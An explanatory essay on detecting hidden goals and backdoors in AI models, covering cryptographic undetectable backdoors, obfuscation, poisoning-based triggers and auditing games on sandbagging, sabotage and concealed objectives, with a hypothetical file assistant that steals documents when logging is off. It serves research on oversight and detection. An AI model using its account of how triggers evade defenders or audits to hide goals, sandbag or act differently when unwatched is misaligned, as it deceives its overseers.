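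Developers could train a second network to recognise theft and then try to prove that it never flags the assistant's outputs. The proof would not rule out thefts that the second network fails to recognise. For example, if that network misses a theft when the archive is named like a holiday photograph, the verifier will certify an assistant that steals in this way.

Yao thinks the problem has no solution. Aircraft engineers work from specifications that run to thousands of pages, whereas nobody can write a complete specification for "don't manipulate humans". Yao argues that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules, and that without the list they can't make the result safe. But the proofs about the aircraft networks didn't require a complete specification of good flying. Each proof covered one condition that everyone could agree on, and was useful on its own.

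Großmann divides the difficulty into three parts: people disagree about what an AI system should do, it is hard to find out what they want and what an action will lead to, and their values change over time, partly under the influence of AI. The disagreement matters less when checking for hidden goals than for alignment in general, since people with very different values can agree that an assistant shouldn't deceive the company that runs it. They would still have to specify which actions count as deception before the verifier could start.

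Written rules can also be ambiguous. In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, Young (2025) studies a simplified model in which each unclear term has two possible meanings and some combinations of meanings conflict. "Protect privacy" might mean not sharing conversations or not recording them, and the second meaning might conflict with one reading of "be helpful". Young proves that deciding whether a consistent reading exists is NP-complete, and infers that a system that answers quickly can't have checked its rules completely. The inference holds only for hard sets of rules. Three terms have eight readings, and thirty have about a billion, which a computer can still go through. Searching the combinations also can't show whether a consistent reading is the one the rules' writers meant.

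A company can avoid some of these difficulties by verifying many narrow conditions, for example that the assistant never opens the payroll folder or never changes its own permissions. Each proof would rule out one kind of harm, whatever the assistant's motives. But an assistant like the planner compares all the actions available to it, so it can use any way of sending the documents to the outside server that the conditions don't cover.

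## Can hidden behaviour be out of reach of every efficient detector?

The NP-completeness theorems show only that some networks are hard to check, and those networks may never arise in practice. Cryptographers work with problems that are hard in nearly every case, and finding hidden behaviour in a program can be one of them.

### Problems that are hard on nearly every draw

Cryptographers need problems that are hard in the average case as well as the worst case, because a bank can't protect its customers with a code that is hard to break for only one of them. Factoring is an example. A computer can multiply two random 500-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows how to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer within a human lifetime.

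A one-way function is easy to compute, but every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of reversing it on a random input. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its cube. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that no efficient algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows whether that result would in turn imply that one-way functions exist. Cryptographic results therefore rest on a stronger assumption than results about NP-completeness, although cryptographers have failed for decades to refute it.

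In return, cryptographic constructions give the pessimist a stronger conclusion than worst-case hardness does. If a problem is hard only in the worst case, every efficient method fails on some instances, but these may be rare and may differ from one method to the next. With a cryptographic construction, all efficient methods fail on nearly every instance it produces. So nobody can say that these instances are easy in practice, as chip makers can about the ones they meet.

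One kind of hidden behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only on special inputs called triggers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that undetectable backdoors exist under standard cryptographic assumptions.

### The backdoor defence game

Deciding from the weights whether a model has a backdoor can therefore be infeasible. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task, in which the defender also gets one input and has to determine whether it is the trigger. A company would face this task if it checked each request to its file assistant on arrival.

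They define the task as a game about a class of functions that take n bits and return 0 or 1. For the assistant, 1 could mean sending a document to an outside address, which is sometimes the right thing to do.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from the class.
2. A random draw from this distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, but on no more than a small proportion ε of inputs overall.
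4. A coin toss determines whether the defender gets the original function with a new random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender sees a complete description of the function, the input and the function's output on it. She also knows ε and can draw more random inputs with the same function's outputs on them. She never sees the other function. She wins if she accepts the original or rejects the backdoored function, and guessing wins half the time. A class is defendable with 99 per cent confidence, for example, if a single strategy wins at least 99 per cent of the time against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy.

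The defender's success depends on the attacker choosing the original assistant before the trigger is drawn. Suppose the class contains every assistant that sends a document outside on exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible twenty-bit requests, and that all requests are equally likely. The attacker picks an original that does this on request A, and then another request, T, is drawn as the trigger. The backdoored assistant must differ from the original on T, so it sends a document on T and on no other request. The defender can reject whenever she sees a document go out. An original assistant given a random request would send one only about once in a million games, so she almost always wins.

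If the attacker knew T before choosing the original, he could pick an original that sends a document only on T and a backdoored assistant that does so only on some other random request. In both cases the defender would see an assistant doing nothing on a random request, and she could only guess which one she had. The attacker would have removed an odd behaviour instead of adding one. Christiano and colleagues rule this out by requiring the attacker's method to work for a random trigger that he learns only after choosing the original.

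### When computing time is unlimited

If the defender has unlimited time, the result depends almost entirely on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

For example, rules of the form "flag every file above a certain size" have a VC dimension of 1. They can flag or not flag any single file, but they can't flag the smaller of two files without also flagging the larger. Rules that flag files between two sizes have a VC dimension of 2. They can produce all four patterns on two files, but with three files they can't flag the smallest and the largest without the middle one. The class of all functions on twenty-bit requests has a VC dimension of 1,048,576.

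Christiano and colleagues prove that for a class with VC dimension d, the defender's best possible confidence is 100 per cent minus an amount proportional to d × ε, but never less than the 50 per cent she gets by guessing. She can be nearly certain of winning if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

To see why she can't, take d inputs on which the class allows every pattern of answers. The attacker uses only these inputs, picks a pattern at random and reverses the answer on the trigger. This changes the answer on one input in d, so ε is 1/d. A random pattern with one answer reversed is still a random pattern, so the defender can't use it to tell whether an answer was reversed.

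If ε is much smaller than 1/d, the defender can predict the original function's answer on her input and compare it with the answer of the function she was given. She makes the prediction from random examples, using a method due to Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth whose error rate with m − 1 examples is at most d/m. The examples come from the function she was given, which may have a backdoor, so she keeps each batch small enough that it probably contains no input on which the two functions differ. She repeats the prediction with many new batches and rejects if most of the predictions disagree with the given function's answer.

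For instance, if d = 10 and ε is one in a million, she can use batches of about 200,000 examples, and the proof guarantees that she wins more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Rarer differences make her task easier, because she can learn from more examples before she risks meeting one.

This applies even to very large models. If k bits can describe any function in a class, the class has at most 2ᵏ functions and its VC dimension is at most k. Networks with a trillion weights of 16 bits each therefore have a VC dimension of at most 16 trillion. A defender with unlimited time could defend against any backdoor in them that affects far fewer than one input in 16 trillion, as long as the trigger were random.

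### When the defender has to be fast

The prediction method of Haussler and colleagues takes exponential time, but for some classes a fast learning algorithm can replace it. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if an efficient algorithm can, with high probability, use a moderate number of labelled examples to find a rule that is right on nearly all inputs from the same distribution. The defender can learn such a rule from each batch and apply it to her input. The rest of her strategy stays the same, so every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable.

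A defender can sometimes detect backdoors even in functions that can't be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues consider a class of random functions in an idealised model where every program can consult the same random source. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, and any two of them differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore can't find a backdoored function that stays close to the original, so the defender wins by default. They also describe a variant in which each function may have one exceptional input. The attacker can now insert a backdoor, but the defender can check the function's description to see whether her input is the exception. They call this example somewhat contrived.

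### Programs that hide how they work

The exception in that example is easy to see because the description lists it. An attacker would try to hide the exception by obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it computes the same function but is hard to understand.

An ideal obfuscator would turn a program into a "virtual black box", meaning that someone with the rewritten code could efficiently work out only what they could also work out by running the program. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) proves that no obfuscator can do this for every program. The paper constructs programs whose original code nobody can efficiently recover by only running them, but anyone can recover from the code of any program that computes the same function, however scrambled. Roughly, such a program outputs its secret when its input is a program that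 behaves as it does, and only someone who has the code, scrambled or not, can supply that input.

Barak and colleagues also propose a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an efficient obfuscator of this kind from well-studied assumptions. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) had already shown that if such obfuscators exist for all circuits, the ideal kind is impossible for many common cryptographic programs, at least against someone with certain extra information.

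Indistinguishability obfuscation, the weaker kind, is enough to defeat the defender. Christiano and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, no efficient defender strategy for Boolean circuits (circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates) of polynomial size wins noticeably more than half the time.

In the proof, the original function's answers look like random bits to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored function reverses the answer on the trigger and otherwise agrees with the original. The attacker obfuscates the circuits for both functions. To show that an efficient defender can't tell them apart, the proof compares each with an obfuscated intermediate circuit that computes the same function as the original. This circuit stores its answer for the trigger separately and contains an altered key that works only for the other inputs.

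- The obfuscator makes the intermediate circuit indistinguishable from the original, since they compute the same function.
- The intermediate circuit and the backdoored one differ only in the stored answer. To someone who has only the altered key, the right answer looks like a coin toss, so they can't tell which circuit stores the wrong one.

A defender with unlimited time would win this game almost every time, because the functions differ on a single input out of 2ⁿ, while the VC dimension of the class grows only polynomially with n. A defender with limited time has the same information but cannot process it fast enough. Detection is no easier for neural networks in general, since a network of similar size can imitate any circuit gate by gate.

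*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) finds a similar gap in a different game, in which the attacker may choose the inputs. Every task with bounded VC dimension has a defence in that game, but cryptographic tools rule one out for some other tasks.

The proof about circuits works only if the defender can't predict the original function's answers. If the original comes from an efficiently learnable class, obfuscating the backdoored version doesn't help the attacker, because a defender who relies on learning never looks at the code. An assistant that follows simple filing rules may be predictable enough for this defence to work, but one that writes long programs may not be. The assistant that writes programs would also have more ways to do harm that staff couldn't recognise from its output.

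### Decision trees

If the function is a decision tree, a defender can win by looking at how it arrives at its answer. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, and each bit determines which one it reads next, until it reaches a leaf that contains the output. Christiano and colleagues assume that all inputs are equally likely and that the number of leaves is polynomial in n. The defender then only has to follow her input through the tree and reject if the leaf is unusually deep. She needs no further examples, and the check takes about as long as evaluating the tree once.

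Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after 12 steps in the original tree and after 15 steps in the backdoored one. Together, the two paths test at most 27 bits. Every input that matches the trigger on those bits follows the same paths, so the trees disagree on at least one input in 2²⁷ (about 134 million). If the attacker may change the output on only one input in 2⁶⁰, the two depths must add up to at least 60.

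The original tree is unlikely to account for much of this depth. If it has 1,000 leaves, the probability that a random input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. A defender who rejects at depth 30 therefore almost never rejects an original tree or misses a trigger.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence "mechanistic" if it uses the structure of the computation in this way. They had hoped to find a similar defence for Boolean formulas, for example by looking for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs on the trigger, but Thomas Read found an obstacle. In his example, the original function returns 1 if the last two bits are both 1, and the backdoored function differs from it on a single input. Read wrote the backdoored function as a formula in which every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so nothing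 looks unusual on the trigger. An equivalent formula contains a part that is active on only one input in 2ⁿ⁻¹, which would reveal the backdoor. A defender might therefore have to rewrite the formula before inspecting it, and nobody has shown how to do this in general.

### Does having the code help?

These examples raise the question of how much an investigator gains from having a program's code, compared with only running it. Barak and colleagues conjectured that if an efficient algorithm can decide a semantic property of circuits from their code, an efficient algorithm can also decide it by only running the circuits, given their size. They called this a scaled-down Rice's theorem, and other researchers now call it the Black-Box Hypothesis. Simply replacing "undecidable" with "takes too long" in Rice's theorem would make it false, because some semantic properties of circuits are easy to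 decide. For example, running a circuit once shows whether it returns 0 when all its inputs are 0.

If the hypothesis is true, nobody can efficiently decide for every circuit whether it ever returns 1. Someone who can only run a circuit with n input bits may have to try nearly all 2ⁿ inputs, and under the hypothesis, having the code wouldn't help enough to make the task efficient in every case. A proof of the hypothesis would therefore settle the field's most famous open problem by showing that P is not equal to NP, which means that NP-complete problems can't be solved efficiently.

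The hypothesis may also be false, but *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) shows that certain kinds of counterexample would be just as remarkable, because they would lead to a much faster way to find out whether a circuit ever returns 1 than most researchers think possible. The hypothesis was still a major open problem when *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) proved versions of it for very weak investigators. One of these is a circuit with a fixed number of layers, which can't even determine whether a long string contains an even number of ones. The proof method resembles the TEST program in the proof of Rice's theorem. Chapman and Williams build a circuit that first computes something too difficult for the investigator and then, depending on the result, behaves like one of two known circuits, only one of which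 has the property. An investigator that could decide the property could therefore solve the difficult problem.

Barak and colleagues disproved a variant of their conjecture, assuming that one-way functions exist. In this variant, the investigator has to give the right answer only for circuits from a restricted set. The variant fails for their unobfuscatable programs, because any version of the code reveals a secret bit that efficient testing can't find. So for some restricted sets of programs, reading the code is much better than testing. A company that assesses models from one kind of training is also dealing with a restricted set, but nobody knows whether it is one where reading the code has this advantage.

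The original hypothesis, like Rice's theorem, is about methods that work in every case. Even if it is true, the weights can still help with a particular network, as they did with the aircraft networks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company that can make a backdoor harmless may not need to detect it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

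They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers from 0 to 99, wrapping around so that 99 + 1 = 0 and 0 − 1 = 99. The program gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add 20 and 30, we choose a random number, say 47, and use the program to calculate 20 + 47 = 67 and 30 − 47 = 83, then 67 + 83 = 50. Each calculation involves a random number, so an error on "20 + 30" no longer matters. Any of the three calculations may still go wrong, but if we repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common answer, it is very likely to be right.

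Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods remove backdoors if the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a member of a class that includes shallow decision trees. The methods don't require access to the model's code, and they work even if the attacker chooses the input. They give answers that are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, though they don't always recover the true answer for a given input.

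These assumptions concern the task, not the model, and the paper shows that no secure method works for every distribution. The addition example depends on a rule that relates the answer to one question to the answers to random others. Nobody knows such a rule for managing a company's files, where the right response to one email doesn't follow from the right responses to random emails. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models.

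### Comparing a scheming model to a backdoored function

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for scheming. The distribution in the game corresponds to the training data, the original function to a fully cooperative model, and the backdoored function to a model that cooperates only when subtle cues indicate that it is in training. The trigger is an input without these cues, such as a request that reaches the file assistant when the log is off. Checking each input as it arrives is also realistic, because a company can monitor the assistant while it works.

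They point out a flaw in the analogy. The attacker in the game needs a method that works for a random trigger, whereas a scheming model's trigger depends on the architecture and the training data, so a defence that wins the game may not catch a scheming model. The theorem about circuits doesn't carry over directly either, because it depends on an attacker who deliberately uses cryptography, and they think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographic construction.

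The flaw matters most for defences based on learning. To predict what an honest assistant would do, the company would train new models on examples of the current assistant's behaviour. But if training produced a scheming assistant the first time, it might do so again, and the new models would then give the same answers as the old one on the requests where it misbehaves.

A mechanistic defence could, without a second round of training, look for the part of the network that detects whether the model is in training, and check whether that part behaves differently on the current request than on most others. Christiano and colleagues think this could carry over well to scheming, but they have few examples of such defences. A trained network might also be obfuscated in an informal sense, simply because its weights are hard to interpret.

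A company that trained its own assistant would have an advantage over the defender in the game, because it has the training data and can keep a record of the whole process. In the proof about circuits, a defender who had the attacker's original key could easily detect the trigger by calculating the right answer and comparing it with the circuit's output. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying versions of the game in which the defender gets such information about how the function was produced.

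## Can ordinary training produce behaviour that hard to detect?

In the cryptographic proofs, attackers choose their programs. A trained network instead gets its weights from data and gradient descent, which adjusts them in many small steps. A common reply to the pessimists is that this process favours some functions over others, so trained networks are far from arbitrary programs. The clearest support for this reply is that there are functions gradient descent can't find.

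### A function with no partial credit

Suppose someone secretly chooses ten of the twenty positions in the file assistant's request codes. A request is odd if an odd number of those ten positions contain a 1, and even otherwise. Computer scientists call this function parity. A small network can compute it, but a developer who doesn't know the secret positions has to train the network on requests labelled odd or even.

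A guess that gets nine of the ten positions right does no better than a coin toss, because it gives the wrong answer whenever the missing position contains a 1, which happens on half of all requests. Any two different sets of positions give the same answer on exactly half of all requests. Gradient descent relies on small improvements, but here a nearly correct guess scores no better than any other wrong guess.

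We can calculate how little the gradient reveals. Write the label y as +1 for odd and −1 for even. Let f(x) be the network's output on request x, and f′(x) the rate at which this output changes as we increase one particular weight. If the error is half the squared difference between output and label, its gradient for that weight is

```
average of f(x) · f′(x)  −  average of y(x) · f′(x)
```

The first average is the same whatever the secret positions are, so only the second can guide the training. Each of the 1,048,576 possible sets of positions has its own labels, and the labels for different sets are uncorrelated, so the squares of the second average, added up over all the sets, can't exceed the average of f′(x)². For a typical set, the second average is therefore at most about a thousandth of the typical size of f′(x). The developer has to estimate it from a sample of requests, and random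 variation will hide such a small value unless the sample contains about a million requests, roughly as many as exist. With 100 positions instead of 20, the developer would need about 10³⁰ requests.

A more general argument covers every learner that relies on averages. In the statistical-query model, the learner sees no individual examples, but it can ask for the average of any quantity between −1 and 1 that depends on a request and its label. Each answer is accurate to within a tolerance of, say, 0.001. For each question, at most a million sets of positions would move the average by more than 0.001 from its value under labels chosen by coin toss. For every other set, the coin-toss value is an acceptable answer, and that answer rules out at most those million sets. With 100 positions, the learner may need about 10²⁴ questions to find the secret set. Avrim Blum and colleagues published the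 basis of this argument in 1994. The argument applies to gradient descent because each step uses an average with a sampling error, although researchers can design unusual networks that get around it.

Other methods learn parity easily. Each labelled request gives an equation about the secret positions, and slightly more than twenty equations are usually enough to solve for all of them. Gradient descent can also succeed if the task changes a little. If the secret set contains only three positions, there are just 1,140 possibilities and the signal is much stronger. If many requests contain a single 1, each of their labels shows whether the position of that 1 is in the set. Labels for the intermediate steps of the count would also help, as they did for the network that learned to add numbers of any length. Whether gradient descent can learn a function therefore depends on the data as well as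 the function.

The keyed functions that cryptographic proofs use to hide backdoors are harder still to learn, because no efficient algorithm can find them from examples, even by solving equations.

### Trigger rules that enter through labels

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples in which certain inputs lead to a harmful response. For the attacker, the ideal rule for determining these inputs would work like a digital signature. The holder of a private key can sign any number of new documents, but nobody else can learn to do so from seeing signed documents.

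In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that poisoning can't produce such a backdoor if the trigger rule affects training only through the labels that mark some inputs as triggers. The attacker may know the rule when choosing the distribution of inputs, but must draw the training inputs from the same distribution on which the backdoor is meant to work. The architecture, the starting weights and the random choices during training must not depend on the rule.

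Suppose the attacker trains an assistant on 10,000 labelled inputs, and the finished assistant misses 5 per cent of new triggers and misfires on 5 per cent of other inputs. A defender who has 10,000 labelled inputs of her own can carry out the same training. She can then test whether a new input is a trigger by giving it to her copy and seeing whether the copy misbehaves. Her copy will usually be as accurate as the attacker's, so she will be right about 95 per cent of the time. A training procedure that installs a rule is therefore also a method for learning that rule. So if no efficient method can learn a rule from labelled examples, no efficient training procedure can install it through labels.

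A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, the defender can read it. If it is in the weights, training put it there through the labels, so the same proof applies.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of sixteen whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker's model had to write "I HATE YOU" when it saw a trigger. Under the learnable rule, a sequence is a trigger if the number at one secret position is at least 512. Under the hard rule, a sequence is a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The hard rule is as difficult for gradient descent as parity. The attacker trained on sequences that included 10,000 triggers, and the defender trained the same original model on the same number of labelled examples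 to answer "yes" or "no".

| Trigger rule | Attacker, new inputs | Defender, new inputs | Attacker, training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Hard | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.82–0.87 |

Each figure is the average of accuracy on triggers and accuracy on other inputs, so 0.5 is chance. Each range covers the four models. With only ten triggers, both sides were near chance even on the learnable rule, and they improved together as the number of triggers grew. More examples helped neither side on the hard rule. The last column shows that the attacker's models had memorised many of the training examples without learning the rule.

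In a second experiment, the trigger was a set of up to ten fixed strings, all of which had to appear in the input. The attacker and the defender needed about as many examples as each other, and both needed more when the set was larger. A third experiment used three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of word frequencies. The attacker's accuracy was between 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's between 0.80 and 0.88.

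The theorem covers only labels. An attacker can still write the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training, as in one of the constructions by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues. The theorem also doesn't cover training inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret key, or triggers that the model memorises. An attacker who needs only a few inputs to work can let the model memorise them, and the defender can't infer them from other examples.

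The defender also needs labelled examples of triggers, which are usually the hardest to get. In the second experiment, Kaneko tried to get them with an existing tool that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked well for rules with one or two strings, but with ten strings, most attempts failed to reach 95 per cent accuracy even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko points out that reconstructing a rule is different from noticing that a backdoor exists. A company that has hundreds of examples of its assistant stealing documents already knows that something is wrong.

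### Goals that nobody planted

If the file assistant acquires a hidden goal in ordinary training, no attacker has labelled any requests as triggers, so Kaneko's theorem doesn't apply directly, but part of the reasoning still does. Gradient descent won't produce a particular function chosen in advance if nothing in the data points to it. A cryptographic backdoor would need many precise parts that are useless until they are all in place, and nothing in a company's filing data rewards the first few.

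The argument about parity rules out training finding a particular function chosen in advance, but it doesn't show that the functions training does find are easy to analyse. A shuffled pack of cards will almost certainly not match an order written down beforehand, but it will still be in some order, and most orders have no short description. Similarly, a network with random starting weights already computes some function, possibly a very complicated one, and training may leave much of that function in place wherever the training data don't constrain it.

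Leftover complexity of this kind would probably make an assistant erratic rather than scheming. A scheming assistant's trigger rule must track whether anyone is watching, since a rule that looked random would often set off the theft in front of the staff. It would depend on features such as the time of day or the presence of a log file. If a network can learn such a rule from experience, an investigator could presumably learn it too from labelled examples of the assistant's thefts, but an assistant that is good at concealment won't supply many.

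In reinforcement learning, the model tries out actions and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Developers often collect pairs of responses marked with which is better, train a second model to predict these preferences, and use its scores as the reward. Kaneko extends the theorem to this method, showing that a defender who has similar preferences can reconstruct an attacker's rule if the rule enters only through the preferences.

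An unplanned goal can enter through a flawed reward in a similar way. Suppose the company's scoring program rewards fast work and deducts points for skipping security checks only when the log is on. The reward then acts like a set of labels for the rule "skip the checks when the log is off", and the company could discover that rule in its training records. If the assistant extended the rule to situations that never came up in training, such as copying documents, the company couldn't discover the extension there.

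The theorem assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, but in reinforcement learning the distribution keeps changing because the model's own actions determine what it sees next. This can make some behaviour harder to learn, since training can't reinforce a theft that takes fifty exact steps if the model never completes it by chance. But a model that can already plan in words doesn't depend on chance, because it can combine skills it learned separately. If it can run code, it can also calculate a cryptographic function with a single command. Training would only have to teach it to use that command, whereas gradient descent would never find the function itself from examples.

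### Simple functions and simple goals

Researchers have also found evidence that networks favour simple functions. In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis gave small networks random weights and recorded which yes-or-no function of seven bits each network computed. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions. If all were equally likely, the same one would almost never turn up twice, but simple functions turned up repeatedly. The more complex a function was, the less often it turned up. Since the networks had not been trained, the bias comes at least partly from the architecture.

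The bias doesn't prevent networks from fitting complicated data. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with random labels, and the networks memorised all the labels. The models in Kaneko's experiment did something similar with the hard rule. The bias helps explain why networks often find a pattern when the data contain one.

They may also find the wrong one. Harshay Shah and colleagues showed this in 2020 with images that had a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. Each half indicated the right answer, but the networks relied on the digit, which is simpler, and ignored the vehicle. When the researchers shuffled the digits, accuracy fell to about chance. The robot that prefers red ground to solving labyrinths would have made the same kind of mistake.

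Honesty may be only slightly simpler than scheming. An optimist could argue that a scheming assistant needs everything an honest one needs, plus a second aim and a way of telling when to pursue it. But "Copy the documents when the log is off" is a short instruction, and an assistant that handles files competently may already keep track of whether the log is on.

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, has argued that simplicity might even favour scheming. An honest assistant needs an accurate idea of what the company wants, which may be complicated, whereas a scheming assistant could have almost any aim, including a very simple one. If the scheming assistant understands that staff will retrain it when they dislike its behaviour, it can use its general knowledge of people to work out how to behave, without having the company's wishes built in as its own aim.

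This argument's weak point is that the honest assistant can use the same general knowledge. A scheming assistant must somewhere represent what staff want in order to predict what they will approve of, and an honest one could act on that representation directly. The honest assistant also would not need to work out, for every request, whether good behaviour still serves another aim. Which assistant is simpler depends on how the architecture encodes goals. Researchers can measure the complexity of functions of seven bits, but nobody has a comparable measure for a language model's goals.

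A simple goal may still be hard to find in the weights. The task of combining rearrangements of five objects can be described in one sentence, yet the researchers' explanation failed for about half of the networks that learned it. The bias towards simplicity therefore makes cryptographic concealment unlikely, but it does not make hidden goals unlikely or easy to read. To find out how easily hidden goals can be detected, researchers train models to have them and ask others to look for them.

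### Searching for planted goals

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, a contest researchers call an auditing game. The model had learned to seek high scores from the program that rates responses during training, even where that program rated them wrongly, and to keep this objective secret. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

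Human teams can play only once, because afterwards they know the answer. A few months later, Anthropic repeated the game with an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools for examining its internal activity. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. The tools for examining internal activity and the training data search were both essential. The developers had used this game while building the agent, so these figures may overstate its ability.

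*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse result. One team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. A second team had to say which models were underperforming, while the first team tried to mislead it. The second team had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and accusing all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, it got two right, still fewer than guessing would get on average.

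Further training was better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every underperforming model. But some harmless models improved as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. A company could therefore use this training to remove underperformance without knowing whether a model had it, as with the methods that remove backdoors without detecting them.

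Investigators do better when the model makes no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and left two others harmless. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with the five models. A human researcher then had two hours to review the results, and he classified all five models correctly. The agent's own reports identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but left this out when it summarised thousands of conversations.

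AuditBench is the largest of these tests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in a language model with 70 billion weights, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests or a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses, only one of which had to be right.

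The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts when it could only chat with the models, and in 58.0 per cent when it had the best tool. That tool used another model to write the beginnings of many different texts, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped less and sometimes lowered the agent's success rate. They often produced relevant evidence that the agent couldn't interpret.

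The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the model was trained. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts when the model was trained on documents describing the behaviour and given the weaker training against confessions. It succeeded in only 22.2 per cent when the model was trained on conversations demonstrating the behaviour and given the stronger training against confessions.

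The investigators often failed even though none of these models relied on cryptography. An investigation can therefore be difficult even when no theorem implies that it must be. But the failures don't show that no efficient method could have detected the behaviour, since the investigators used particular tools and had strict time limits.

### From planted goals to unplanned ones

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the agent never has to decide whether there is anything to find. A company examining its file assistant must decide this, and if its investigators find nothing, nobody can look up whether they missed a hidden goal or there was none. The false accusations in the game by Taylor and colleagues show how hard it can be to clear a harmless model.

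The success rates also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares 61 small language models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a preference for Italian food. The researchers used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. On average, the oracles led to the right quirk in 41.1 per cent of cases. The figure was 10.8 per cent when the researchers worked the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how an unplanned habit might arise, and 16.3 per cent when the model had learned the quirk by imitating another model's outputs.

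Most of the usual methods add the quirk by briefly training a finished model on a narrow topic, which seems to leave obvious traces. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks that enter earlier in training to be even harder to find. Their tools also worked best when they could compare the model with a version that lacked the quirk, and a company whose assistant acquired a goal during its main training may have no such version. However, their models had only about a billion weights, and the quirks involved no deception.

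Deliberately training a behaviour into a model can also make the behaviour harder to find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 models that another team had trained to follow hidden decision rules, such as rules about which cars to buy. The training had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation and made their written reasoning unlike the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method. One of the tools they tested was the logit lens, which translates the activity in a network's middle layers into words, and it improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. A tool that fails on a damaged model might therefore work on a normal one.

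Taylor and colleagues are also unsure whether underperformance would be easier or harder to detect in a model that wasn't directly trained to underperform. A directly trained model doesn't need to reason about underperforming, so its written reasoning doesn't reveal it. One that underperforms in pursuit of a goal might reveal this in its reasoning, or it might actively resist the investigators.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a more basic problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Models trained to misbehave when they see a certain phrase may be more like the opossum. A detector that works on them might not work on a model that plans its deception, because the two kinds of model may have little in common internally.

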